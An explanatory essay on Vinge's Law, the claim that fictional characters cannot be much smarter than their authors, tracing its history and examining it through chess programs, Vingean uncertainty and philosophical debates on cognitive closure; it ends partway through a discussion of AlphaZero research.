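# Vinge's Law: can fiction portray characters smarter than their authors?

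## What is Vinge's Law, and where does it come from?

Vinge's Law is the claim that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. It is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science fiction writer who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, was also a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. The idea grew out of a rejection letter from John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, who turned down Vinge's story about a person of superhuman intelligence and told him that nobody could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes fiction and also writes about artificial intelligence, later gave the idea its usual wording. Nobody has proved it, and it is a law only in the informal sense that Murphy's law is.

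### "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that in 1962, during his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His subject was intelligence amplification, which means raising a human's or an animal's intelligence with drugs, surgery, genes or computers. He thought that because memory is only the retrieval of information, hardware could extend human reason as well. In his plot, scientists would try the device on chimpanzees before they tried it on the human hero. When he described this to his younger sister, she found it dull apart from the chimpanzee. Vinge saw her point, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero" until he was famous.

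Campbell liked the chimpanzee too, and bought the story. "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* in March 1966, according to Vinge's *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993). Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee who would rather read science fiction than study history. He lives in the Labyrinth, a maze of secret government tunnels under the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, where researchers have linked his brain to an advanced optical computer. To program that computer, they had to connect it to Files Central, which stores everything the United States government knows, and apparently nobody disconnected it afterwards.

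Norman starts getting straight A's without studying. Meanwhile, the daily traffic out of Files climbs from about 10¹⁰ bits to 10¹⁴, and the technicians blame a mechanical fault. By the time the general in charge investigates, somebody has drawn about 10¹⁵ bits, the entire store. Norman believes his keepers will kill him for it. He packs his favourite books, shouts the right passwords at a series of hidden doors and finds a light aircraft with the key in the ignition. He takes off for the border but stalls the plane almost at once.

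The story shows Norman's amplified intelligence mostly as recall. When he walks past an army truck, he remembers its maintenance manual. When he tries to recall a password, he gets a paragraph of matrix algebra, which makes him scream. Dr. Dunbar, the project's mathematician, credits him with high intelligence and the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. A bright teenager could write all of this. A chimpanzee raised towards the human level ends up roughly as intelligent as the author, whereas a human with the same device would start at that level and surpass it.

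### Which story did Campbell reject?

In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge explains that he never wrote the "important" story, the sequel about the first amplified human. "Once I tried ..." he writes, and Campbell's letter in reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry *Vinge's Law* on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, opens with this passage.

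On this telling there are two stories about amplified or superhuman people. Vinge never wrote the sequel. He did try something like it, and Campbell rejected that. Later writers have tended to fold the two together, each in a slightly different way:

- In the web essay *YouCannotWriteThatStory* (2005), Campbell answers a "proposed tale" about an amplified human, in other words: "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!"
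- The blogger behind Ramshackle Vampire (2012) has Vinge set his human story aside, sell the chimpanzee one, and then send Campbell the original, which comes back.
- The Lifeboat Foundation, which cites Vinge's own collection, writes only that he "proposed" a story about a human with amplified intelligence.
- In Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), the proposal has become a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!".

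That last version comes from a summary of an essay by the science fiction author Ted Chiang. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang wrote that Vinge submitted a story about a superintelligent character to Campbell in the 1960s. He didn't mention a sequel, and the summary's writer added one in a parenthesis.

Vinge's account is the only first-hand one, and it supports Chiang's version, in which the rejected story was a separate one on a similar theme. The Ramshackle Vampire version can be true only if Vinge finished and submitted the story he says he never wrote. It also calls "Bookworm, Run!" his first published story, although SF Encyclopedia lists "Apartness" in *New Worlds* for June 1965, nine months earlier. Vinge calls "Bookworm, Run!" the first story he wrote that sold, which can be true even if it was published second. It is less certain whether he sent Campbell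 a full manuscript. The phrase "letter of rejection" suggests that he did, but "tried" could also describe part of a story or an outline. Vinge gives no date in the passage, but Campbell died in 1971, so the letter is no later than that.

Vinge quotes only the opening of the letter, and none of these writers describes the plot of the story that Campbell refused, so his reasons have to be inferred. Campbell may have meant, as Ramshackle Vampire has it, that people lack the intellectual tools to understand a superhuman mind. *YouCannotWriteThatStory* raises the possibility that he meant Vinge couldn't sell the story to him. Classics of Science Fiction finds the refusal puzzling, since Campbell had already published *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about superhumans, and many stories like it. Vinge himself points to "The Idealists", a story in which Campbell had put supermen in disguise. Campbell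 was plainly willing to print stories about superhumans, so he must have objected to something narrower, perhaps to showing a superhuman's thinking up close, or perhaps just to this particular story. As evidence about what fiction can do, the letter is only an experienced editor's opinion of a single story by a young writer.

### From a letter to a law

The moral of the episode, as Vinge called it, was that writers should keep their supermen offstage. He also saw a problem for anyone who tries to imagine the future, because he had extrapolated from ordinary technology and could not follow where it led. He used the term "technological singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unintelligible to us. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed he first used the word "singularity" on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in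 1982. He made the case for the idea in a 1993 essay.

Arbital gives Yudkowsky's rewording as "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." He reasons that to really know how such a character would think, you would have to be that smart yourself, and he supports this with an argument about predicting a chess computer's moves.

Campbell's letter judged one story, while Yudkowsky's rule covers every character in fiction. The word "significantly" allows a character to be a little smarter than the author. The rule also depends on who the author is, whereas Campbell's verdict applied to all authors. If a dull novelist can't write a great physicist, a great physicist who writes novels still might. Campbell's "Neither can anyone else" follows from Yudkowsky's rule only when the character is far smarter than any human who might write the story.

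The name "Vinge's Law" was in use by about the end of 2014, 27 years after Vinge published his account. On 30 December, katydee (2014) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, that Yudkowsky had recently finished a series of posts on writing intelligent characters. Arbital quotes a line from that guide about "a limited violation of Vinge's Law". Somebody may have used the name earlier, and it is not certain that Yudkowsky coined it.

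The law has a nonfiction counterpart, Vinge's Principle, the idea that you cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than you will do. The principle is named after the law, according to the explainer *What is Vinge's principle?*. A related term, Vingean uncertainty, means being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with a chess program, where an observer grows surer of the final result and less sure of the next move.

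Others have reached a similar rule through detective stories. *The Sherlock Holmes Law*, an essay from Scholars Online, states that "A fictional character can think no thought that the author cannot." This is stricter than Yudkowsky's version because it leaves out the word "significantly", and the essay mentions neither Vinge nor Campbell. A post on the blog of The NESS (2021), a sceptics' society, makes the milder claim that it is difficult, rather than impossible, to write a character smarter than oneself.

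### Three claims under one name

People who argue about Vinge's Law often mean different things by it. The name is used for at least three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

1. The claim about knowledge: an author cannot know what a smarter mind would think.
2. The claim about reasoning: an author cannot write reasoning better than any the author can produce or obtain.
3. The claim about readers: an author cannot convince readers that a character is smarter than the author.

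Yudkowsky's stated reason is about knowledge, but his fuller wording, that you cannot have a *realistic* character who is too much smarter than you, is ambiguous. If "realistic" means true to how such a mind would really work, the claim is still about knowledge. If it means believable, the claim is about readers, and his reason does not support it. Readers don't know how a superhuman mind works any more than the author does, so they can judge the portrait only by their own sense of what is clever.

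The Sherlock Holmes Law is about reasoning, and a story in the Scholars Online essay shows why it includes the words "or obtain". In the story, which may be apocryphal, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had to add the numbers from one to a hundred as a punishment at school. He answered 5050 in a second or two, having noticed that 100 + 1, 99 + 2, 98 + 3 and so on all make 101, and that there are fifty such pairs. The essayist argues that no character can have that idea unless the author understands it first. But understanding an idea is much easier than having it. A novelist who would never have thought of the pairing can read about it in five minutes and give it to a ten-year-old character. A character's reasoning can therefore draw on whatever the author can learn from books, friends and experts and understand well enough to write down, as well as on what the author can invent.

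The claim about readers is the weakest of the three, at least in its plain form. Sherlock Holmes is reputed to be a supreme intellect, and many readers have believed in him. Yet the same essayist, who likes the stories, thinks Holmes is smarter than Arthur Conan Doyle only in how quickly and minutely he observes. The essayist concedes that a story may sell as entertainment without winning "genuine credence", and readers who stop to test Holmes's deductions may well stop believing in him.

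Classics of Science Fiction dismisses Campbell's verdict as silly because Campbell had spent years publishing stories about space travel before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. This is a good objection to the view that readers need an author with first-hand experience of the subject, but a much weaker one to the claim about reasoning. A rocket in a story does not have to fly, but an argument in a story is a real argument, exactly as good as the author managed to make it.

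### Three ways to portray intelligence

How much the law limits an author depends on how much of the character's thinking they show. There are three broad approaches.

- Asserted intelligence: the text says that a character is brilliant, or other characters react as if so. Watson keeps telling the reader how brilliant Holmes is.
- Shown results: the reader sees what the character achieves but not how it was worked out. An engineer glances at an arch and names the area under the curve.
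- Shown reasoning: the reader can follow and check the character's thinking. A schoolboy explains that the numbers from one to a hundred make fifty pairs of 101.

A writer can easily say that a character is intelligent, to any degree, and can call one the cleverest being in the galaxy in a single line. Showing the results of that intelligence is only a little harder. The Scholars Online essayist, who admits to a slight grasp of calculus, could still write the engineer at the arch because he knows that calculus can give such an answer, even though he could not work it out at that speed himself. The writer at the NESS makes a similar point about detectives. An author can easily have Holmes solve every case, since the author knows who did it. That writer was impressed instead by how Holmes works through a case.

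Only when a story shows a character's reasoning can readers judge the author's own thinking, or thinking the author has borrowed and understood. Some passages only appear to show reasoning. Holmes explains his inferences, which often strain logic badly according to the Scholars Online essayist, but Doyle can make them turn out right. Once the culprit confesses, a shaky guess looks like a brilliant deduction. A fair test is whether the steps would persuade a careful reader who did not yet know the ending. If they would not, the author has shown a result rather than the reasoning behind it.

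### Speed and quality

Holmes is a clever man, but the character in Campbell's letter was meant to be more than that. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms such a mind could take, two of which matter for fiction. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, not merely faster.

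The Scholars Online essayist illustrates the same distinction with an old computer chip. His first computer, in 1982, had a Z80 processor running at 4 megahertz. A Z80 running at 400 megahertz would be a hundred times faster but could not perform any new operations.

Speed is the easier of the two to write, because authors do not write in real time. According to Arbital, the science fiction writer Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose, though he added that superhumanly intelligent characters remain very hard to write. This advantage runs out if the character is fast enough. An author can spend a year on a minute of the character's thought, but a mind that does a thousand years of human thinking in an afternoon may reach ideas that no writer will live long enough to reach, even if each step is an ordinary one.

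An observer also can't always tell which kind of superiority a character has. Gauss's teacher would have seen a boy who was very quick at sums. A writer who had only that impression, and didn't know he had paired the numbers, would have made the boy do ninety-nine additions in two seconds.

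## Why would an author's intelligence limit a character's?

Yudkowsky's argument for the law starts from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In 1997 it became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a six-game match, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. The champion was Garry Kasparov, who had won their first match 4–2 the year before, as a reader's comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out. Deep Blue's programmers could not play at that level themselves, so they could not have known in advance every move it would choose. Spelled out and carried over to fiction, the argument goes like this:

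1. If you could predict every move that Deep Blue would make, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the moves you predicted.
2. You cannot play chess that well.
3. So you cannot predict every move that Deep Blue would make.
4. To write a mind is to say what it would think next.
5. So you cannot write a mind that thinks better than yours does.

The part about chess is sound, and Vinge's Principle extends it to any agent smarter than you. Arbital limits the principle to tasks too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without a machine's help. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to qualify, because people can play it perfectly, so anyone can write the world's greatest tic-tac-toe player. As Yudkowsky noted in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

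The condition about machines matters more to a writer. An Arbital reader asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its whole program with pencil and paper. In principle a person could, though the reader concedes that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. That person would be following instructions without seeing why any of the moves were good. Chess programs such as Stockfish are now vastly stronger than every human player, even on commodity hardware, according to the lecture slides *Four Data Science Curveballs*. A novelist who barely knows the rules can therefore give a chess prodigy superhuman moves more quickly, by copying them from a laptop. But the program doesn't explain its moves in words, and a story about a prodigy usually needs some of the prodigy's thoughts.

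In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) applies an academic version of the argument to AI safety, as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. The proof works only if "predict" means predicting precisely and consistently, as Yampolskiy defines it, because guessing one decision correctly doesn't make a person as smart as a superintelligence. He grants that people may still do better than chance.

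An amateur could predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still play much worse than it does. Some moves are easy to predict. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it with certainty. Suppose the amateur had a 90 per cent chance of predicting each move in a forty-move game. She would get about 36 right, and her chance of getting all forty right would be roughly 1.5 per cent. If she played her predictions against Kasparov, the four or so mistakes would probably lose her the game.

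### Knowing who will win but not how

Deep Blue's programmers built it to choose the moves that its calculations rated most likely to win, so they could expect it to win without knowing how. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that it contradicts the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

Yudkowsky had worked out the idea some years earlier. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing against "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart. He can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess for both. He concludes that believing Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in one of the very many positions in which Kasparov has won.

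He compares this to being driven to the airport by a local friend in a strange city. At each junction, the passenger has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a completely different route. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, knows the city and plans well enough to manage it.

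Some of his readers objected. One said that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another pointed out that a thermostat lets you predict a room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will switch on. A third reader had a good reply to the pinball example. If you knew the odds of every bounce, you could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, but the odds you would give to each of Kasparov's moves would not tell you that he was going to win unless you also knew that he was trying to.

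The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it does have a target and adjusts its actions to reach it. But it is hard to predict only because you don't know what the weather will be. If you did, you could work the switch yourself. Likewise, the friend driving to the airport knows the streets better than the passenger but need not be any cleverer. In chess, both players can see the whole board, so if you can't predict Kasparov's moves, it is because you lack skill. A lack of skill is a problem for a novelist too, but a lack of knowledge need not be, because an author who writes the drive to the airport can decide where the streets go.

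### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to separate uncertainty about a smarter player from ordinary uncertainty. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities.

At the start of a game, White has twenty legal moves: each of the eight pawns can advance one square or two, and each of the two knights can jump to either of two squares. Somebody who knows only the rules of chess might give each move a 5 per cent chance. Exactly one of the twenty moves must happen, so this forecast is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, *Expected Creative Surprises*, called a similar example facile. The forecast does take no skill, but that makes the example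 useful, because it shows how little you need to know about a player's moves to be confident about the result.

With these odds, RandomBlue is equally likely to choose any of the twenty possible opening moves. You give it a 5 per cent chance of moving the king's pawn two squares, the same chance you give Deep Blue, and your forecasts for the other nineteen moves also match. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue, while you should beat RandomBlue if you can checkmate an opponent who moves at random.

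The forecasts of the result differ because a game consists of many moves. Suppose that in every position a quarter of the legal moves are sound. RandomBlue's chance of playing a sound move forty times in a row is then one in 4⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. Deep Blue plays a sound move nearly every time. You give a move by Deep Blue a 5 per cent chance because you don't know which sound move it will choose, whereas RandomBlue actually chooses its moves at random with that probability.

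Arbital traces the difference to our lack of logical omniscience, the imaginary ability to see at once everything that follows from what you know. A logically omniscient person who had Deep Blue's code would know its next move and give that move a probability of 100 per cent. A RandomBlue that used that person's forecasts to choose its moves would play exactly like Deep Blue.

A real forecaster who knows some chess falls somewhere in between. The 2008 forerunner of RandomBlue drew its moves from Yudkowsky's own forecasts of Kasparov. Yudkowsky expected it to play dreadful moves now and then, such as opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, and wrote that the real Kasparov would never do this. Commenters objected that if he was sure of that, he should have given the move a probability of zero, and then the random player would never make it either. They are right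 if "never" is meant literally, but if a forecaster puts a total of even 5 per cent on terrible moves in each position, the random player has about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one in forty moves. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes a similar opponent, who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You could win or lose that game, whereas you would almost certainly lose to the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen.

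Another commenter asserted, without proof, that a random player using Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves would be extremely strong. This seems plausible, because the closer a forecaster's skill is to the player's, the fewer bad moves the random copy will make. The claim also fits the word "significantly" in Yudkowsky's rule, since an author nearly as clever as a character should seldom be badly wrong about what the character would think.

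### What does a surprising move mean?

Suppose you think move X would give your opponent a 60 per cent chance of winning and move Y only 30 per cent. Your opponent plays Y.

If the opponent is Deep Blue, it played Y because its calculations rated Y above every other legal move, including X. You may have overrated every move you placed above Y, but it is more likely that you made one mistake and underrated Y, so you should now expect a worse result than you did before. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it has picked a bad move at random. You have no reason to change your opinion of Y, and you can expect to win sooner.

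The Go program AlphaGo beat the best human players, yet the Future of Life Institute says that professionals thought it was making mistakes. The institute concludes that anyone who expects AlphaGo to play X and sees it play Y should revise their opinion of X or of Y. AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but the professionals were not good enough to spot its real mistakes.

A surprise therefore tends to confirm whatever you already thought of the player, and this can mislead even an expert. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that, according to one of Deep Blue's designers, a glitch in the first game of the 1997 match made the computer fail to select any of the moves it had analysed and play a random one instead. If so, Deep Blue chose that move as RandomBlue would have, and Kasparov, the world champion, mistook it for a deeper strategy. He won that game, but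 was supposedly so shaken by the machine's apparent intelligence that he never recovered his composure. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston cautions that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected his play.

Readers do the same for characters they already believe to be brilliant. A strange remark that seems deep coming from Holmes would seem silly coming from Watson. An author can therefore get some credit for a character's intelligence without thinking cleverly, at least until readers start to check. But being hard to predict is not enough to make a character intelligent. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might surprise people because it searches among options they find hard to handle, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

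### From predicting a mind to writing one

People can create things that outdo them. Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that played chess better than they did, which was possible because Deep Blue did its own calculating once it was running. A character in a novel does no thinking of its own and has only the thoughts that the author writes down. Writing a mind therefore means, in a way, saying what it would think next, though this differs from predicting what a real mind will think.

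An author needs only a finite number of responses. The argument about Deep Blue shows that your predictions must go wrong somewhere, but they could still be right in the twelve positions that happen to appear in a novel. This helps authors less than it may seem, because the moves anyone can predict are mostly moves anyone would have made. An amateur can be sure that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen, but a novelist can't show that a character is a genius by having her take one. The moves that would impress a reader are mostly among the four the amateur got wrong.

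An author can spend months on a few impressive moves, as in Niven's remark about puzzles, but playing as well as Deep Blue means finding a good move in every position that comes up, within a time limit. The author also chooses the position, which is one of several practical advantages authors have over their characters.

An author also can't be wrong about a character's thoughts in the way a forecaster can be wrong about Deep Blue's next move, which is a fact about a real machine. If a novelist writes that a superhuman detective suspects the gardener, there is no real detective whose suspicions could contradict the novel. The author needs a plausible thought, not the one a real mind of that kind would have had.

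This defeats the argument about prediction, but a similar argument about quality can replace it. If you could find a move as good as Deep Blue's in every position, even a different one, you would play as well as Deep Blue. You can't, so there must be positions in which you can't find such a move. This version doesn't depend on any facts about what the character would really think. But it only rules out matching Deep Blue in every position, so it doesn't show that an author will fail in any particular scene.

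Arbital's example of an alien machine shows how much an author can do without any of this reasoning. If we found a giant machine that seemed very well designed, we might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent even if we didn't know what they wanted. Metal pipes would suggest a need for something hard that keeps its shape, and superconducting cables would suggest an efficient way to move electricity. A novelist can put such a machine in a story and let readers draw the same inference. This is a shown result, in the terms used earlier. Vingean uncertainty allows many such results, because an author who is sure that a smarter mind will succeed can write its success. But the pipes and cables are persuasive because human engineers already understand what they are for.

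The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that somebody must have found any reasoning that appears on the page. That person need not be the author, who can borrow the reasoning, as a novelist might borrow Gauss's trick of adding numbers in pairs.

The source of the idea doesn't have to be a person, either. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents computer-generated puzzles, each with a single solution meant to be counterintuitive and beautiful. In one, White gives check with a rook, leaving both rooks undefended. Black captures one, and White gives up the other with a quiet queen move. Black then can't stop the attack by White's queen and bishop. A novelist could give this idea to a fictional prodigy even if no human player had ever thought of it.

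The weaker conclusion allows a character to be cleverer than the author, and even to have a wider range than any living person by combining what a hundred experts have each worked out separately. But the character can't show reasoning that nobody has found, and the author must be able to recognise good reasoning when somebody else supplies it. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might well understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, even if they had not thought of it. If you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it or switching one on, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work. They were no less intelligent than we are, and with enough physics lessons they could have followed the sketch. The example doesn't settle whether some thoughts would stay out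 of reach after any number of lessons.

### Describing an ability and exercising it

James Wallace Harris, who writes the blog Classics of Science Fiction, thinks Campbell's verdict was wrong from the start. In a March 2025 post, he points out that magazines described space travel long before NASA. He also makes a comparison with animals, borrowed from *An Immense World*, the journalist Ed Yong's book about the *umwelt*, or the world as a creature's senses present it. Harris argues that we may not be able to imagine being a dog, but we can study a dog's senses and work out what it can perceive. He suggests treating a superintelligent person the same way, by describing what such a person could perceive and do.

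Harris thinks that slight enhancements would be enough. The engineered people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* need less sleep, which gives them more time to learn and work. In the film *Gattaca*, people with carefully selected genes are smarter, healthier and more disciplined than their rivals, and get the better jobs. Some real people can see four primary colours instead of three, and the artist Stephen Wiltshire can draw a detailed picture of a city from memory after one helicopter ride. Harris believes that any trait a future human might have already appears in somebody.

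These are good examples of abilities that an author can describe without having them. You can write that a woman sees four primary colours even if you can't see the fourth, and that a dog knows by smell who walked past yesterday even if you smell nothing. You can also write that a man drew the whole of Rome from memory, because a novel doesn't have to include the drawing, though somebody would have to make it if the publisher wanted to print it.

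A story can contain a character's reasoning, whereas it can only describe what a character sees or smells. If a character explains a proof in full, the reader has the proof. Somebody has to do that reasoning for the story to include it in full. An author can describe a great mathematician as freely as Harris describes a dog's nose, and is limited only when writing out the mathematics.

Harris also defends something more modest than what Campbell ruled out, assuming that Vinge's rejected story was about a mind far above the human level. Yudkowsky's rule already allows characters slightly smarter than their authors. Harris calls the godlike superhumans in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* "almost impossible to imagine" and says that they give us little to speculate about realistically. That is close to conceding Campbell's point about minds far beyond our own.

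His objection is much stronger against the claim that an author can't convince readers that a character is smarter than the author. Readers can judge a described ability by its consequences. If Kress's sleepless characters have an extra third of the day to study, it makes sense that they outdo their classmates, and readers can see this without following the characters' thoughts. An author who works out such consequences carefully can make a character's superiority believable, just as earlier writers made space travel believable to people who had never left the ground. Harris admits that he can't fathom relativity, but he could still write a physicist who convinces most readers that she understands it, as long as she never has to explain it.

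## Could a mind be too intelligent for people to understand?

An author can borrow reasoning from a friend, a textbook or a chess program, but only if the author can follow it once someone explains it. According to the strong form of Vinge's Law, a mind could be so much more intelligent than ours that nobody could follow its thinking, however patiently it explained itself. Authors would then have nobody to borrow from, and Campbell's "Neither can anyone else" would be literally true.

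### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge thought a mind could be too intelligent for people to understand. In his Lightspeed interview, he imagined bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. With enough explanation, Twain would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. Vinge thought people could come to understand the changes ordinary inventions bring, as Twain would, but that superhuman intelligence would leave them in the goldfish's position.

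The claim that a mind could be too intelligent for people to understand goes well beyond the argument about Deep Blue, which was about prediction. People can understand things they could not have predicted, as Twain could have learned what a smartphone does.

The comparison gives two clear cases but doesn't settle which of them we would resemble. Twain had language and arithmetic, and he had used a telephone. The goldfish has no language, so nobody can explain anything to it. If language is the dividing line, people might stay in Twain's position however clever the other mind became. Vinge assumed that there was at least one more dividing line above us, but the goldfish example can't establish that.

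A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics accepted his forecast except for the claim that people would find the future unintelligible. The friend said that anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence" would understand it perfectly, and added with a smile that he intended to ride it. Vinge largely agreed. He said that if people used computers to raise their own intelligence, the result would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me" but not to those taking part.

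That helps the friend, but it doesn't help a novelist much, because the novelist's readers haven't had their intelligence amplified either. An amplified author might fully understand an amplified character and still be unable to explain the character to the rest of us. It is also unclear whether someone would still be the same person after amplification. Later in the interview, while discussing extremely long lives, Vinge compared himself with the zygote he had grown from. He was sure that he understood it as well as it had ever understood itself, and equally sure that it didn't understand him.

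### Are some thoughts closed to us?

The philosopher Colin McGinn's term for the goldfish's predicament is *cognitive closure*. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason why the human mind, which also evolved, should be able to grasp everything.

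McGinn's own example was the link between the brain and consciousness. He supposed that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, and he considered two ways we might discover it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain that produces them. Studying the brain shows us cells and chemicals arranged in space, and any theory that explains those observations will only add more things of the same kind. Since neither method reaches a property that connects the brain to consciousness, McGinn concluded that this property was closed to us. He didn't think it was magical, and he thought another kind of mind might understand it easily.

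Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't even ask what they are. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, so Dennett doubted that the answer is beyond them. This is a fair objection to McGinn's example, but it can't show that nothing is beyond us, because we wouldn't be asking about truths as remote from us as electrons are from monkeys.

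If McGinn is right, a novelist can write that a superhuman character has explained consciousness but can't give the explanation, and neither can any expert the novelist consults. The limit would apply only to certain subjects, so the same character could still plan a burglary in steps every reader could follow.

Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) is about experience rather than intelligence. Most bats find their way by sonar, which is unlike any sense we have. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down all day, but that told him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He argued that a complete physical description wouldn't tell him either, because such a description is meant to make sense from any point of view and the experience belongs to a particular one.

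People may be unable to know what it is like to be a bat, even though bats are not more intelligent than people, so this barrier does not depend on a mind being smarter than ours. A novelist might follow every argument a superintelligence made and still not know what it was like to be one. This matters most to an author who wants to narrate from inside such a mind and would have to invent the experience, as anyone writing a story narrated by a dog does.

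The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He bases this on how computers work. A simple calculator does only the sums its makers designed it for, but a machine that can combine a few basic operations in any order can run any program, given enough time and memory. Computers of this kind can differ in speed and memory, but none can compute anything that the others couldn't compute eventually.

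Deutsch thinks that human thought has made a similar jump, from a fixed stock of ideas to an unlimited ability to create explanations and criticise them. If so, quality superintelligence would be impossible, because there is no higher kind of understanding to have. Speed superintelligence would still be possible, but people could make up for its faster thinking and larger memory with patience, notebooks and computers. The goldfish would be no guide to our position, because it never made the jump.

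Deutsch also argues against the idea of a region of reality that we could never explain. Whatever happened there, he says, could affect the part of the world we do understand, so we could not trust our explanations of that part either. He regards belief in such a region as no better than belief in the supernatural. McGinn would not accept the comparison, since he thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that we cannot understand.

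The weak point is the step from computing to understanding. Someone could compute Deep Blue's moves with a pencil without understanding them. Deutsch can answer that people invent explanations as well as follow instructions, and that nobody has found a limit to what they can explain. But if McGinn is right, nobody would expect to have found one.

Even if Deutsch is right, a novelist may not have time to understand a superintelligence's plan. If the shortest intelligible account of the plan filled a million pages, reading it at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about 28 years without a day off. Deutsch's argument would still give the novelist a reason to try to understand shorter plans, because a patient reader could understand everything in them.

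### Smarter in what way?

McGinn places rats, monkeys and humans in a series, and Vinge does the same with goldfish and humans. In a Lit Hub essay on superintelligence, Ted Chiang traces this habit of thought to the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking that ran from plants through animals, humans and angels to God. Most people came to imagine evolution as progress along a line, although Darwin had described it as branching in many directions. Chiang thinks people could not picture a being further along that line, more than human but not supernatural, until they saw evolution this way.

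Chiang doubts that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured along a line. He notes that some cognitive scientists prefer narrower terms, such as attentional control or *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think and want. He suggests that "intelligence" may one day seem as quaint as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released.

If he is right, "smarter than the author" has no single meaning, and an author would do better to decide which abilities a character has. A character who never loses concentration is fairly easy to write, and so is one who remembers every conversation, since the author can look them up in the manuscript. A character who understands other people better than the author does is much harder to write, because readers will judge those insights for themselves.

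Chiang's doubt doesn't refute the law, though. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he meant beings smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative". A mind better than ours at every ability would be ahead of us whether or not those abilities add up to one quantity. But the doubt does make the goldfish comparison less apt for a mind that is far ahead of us in one subject and hopeless in others. Every mind that people have been able to test so far is uneven in this way.

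### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many of the internal representations it had developed independently corresponded closely to concepts that human players use. If people could not understand superhuman thinking, AlphaZero's ideas about chess might well have been meaningless to them.

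In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

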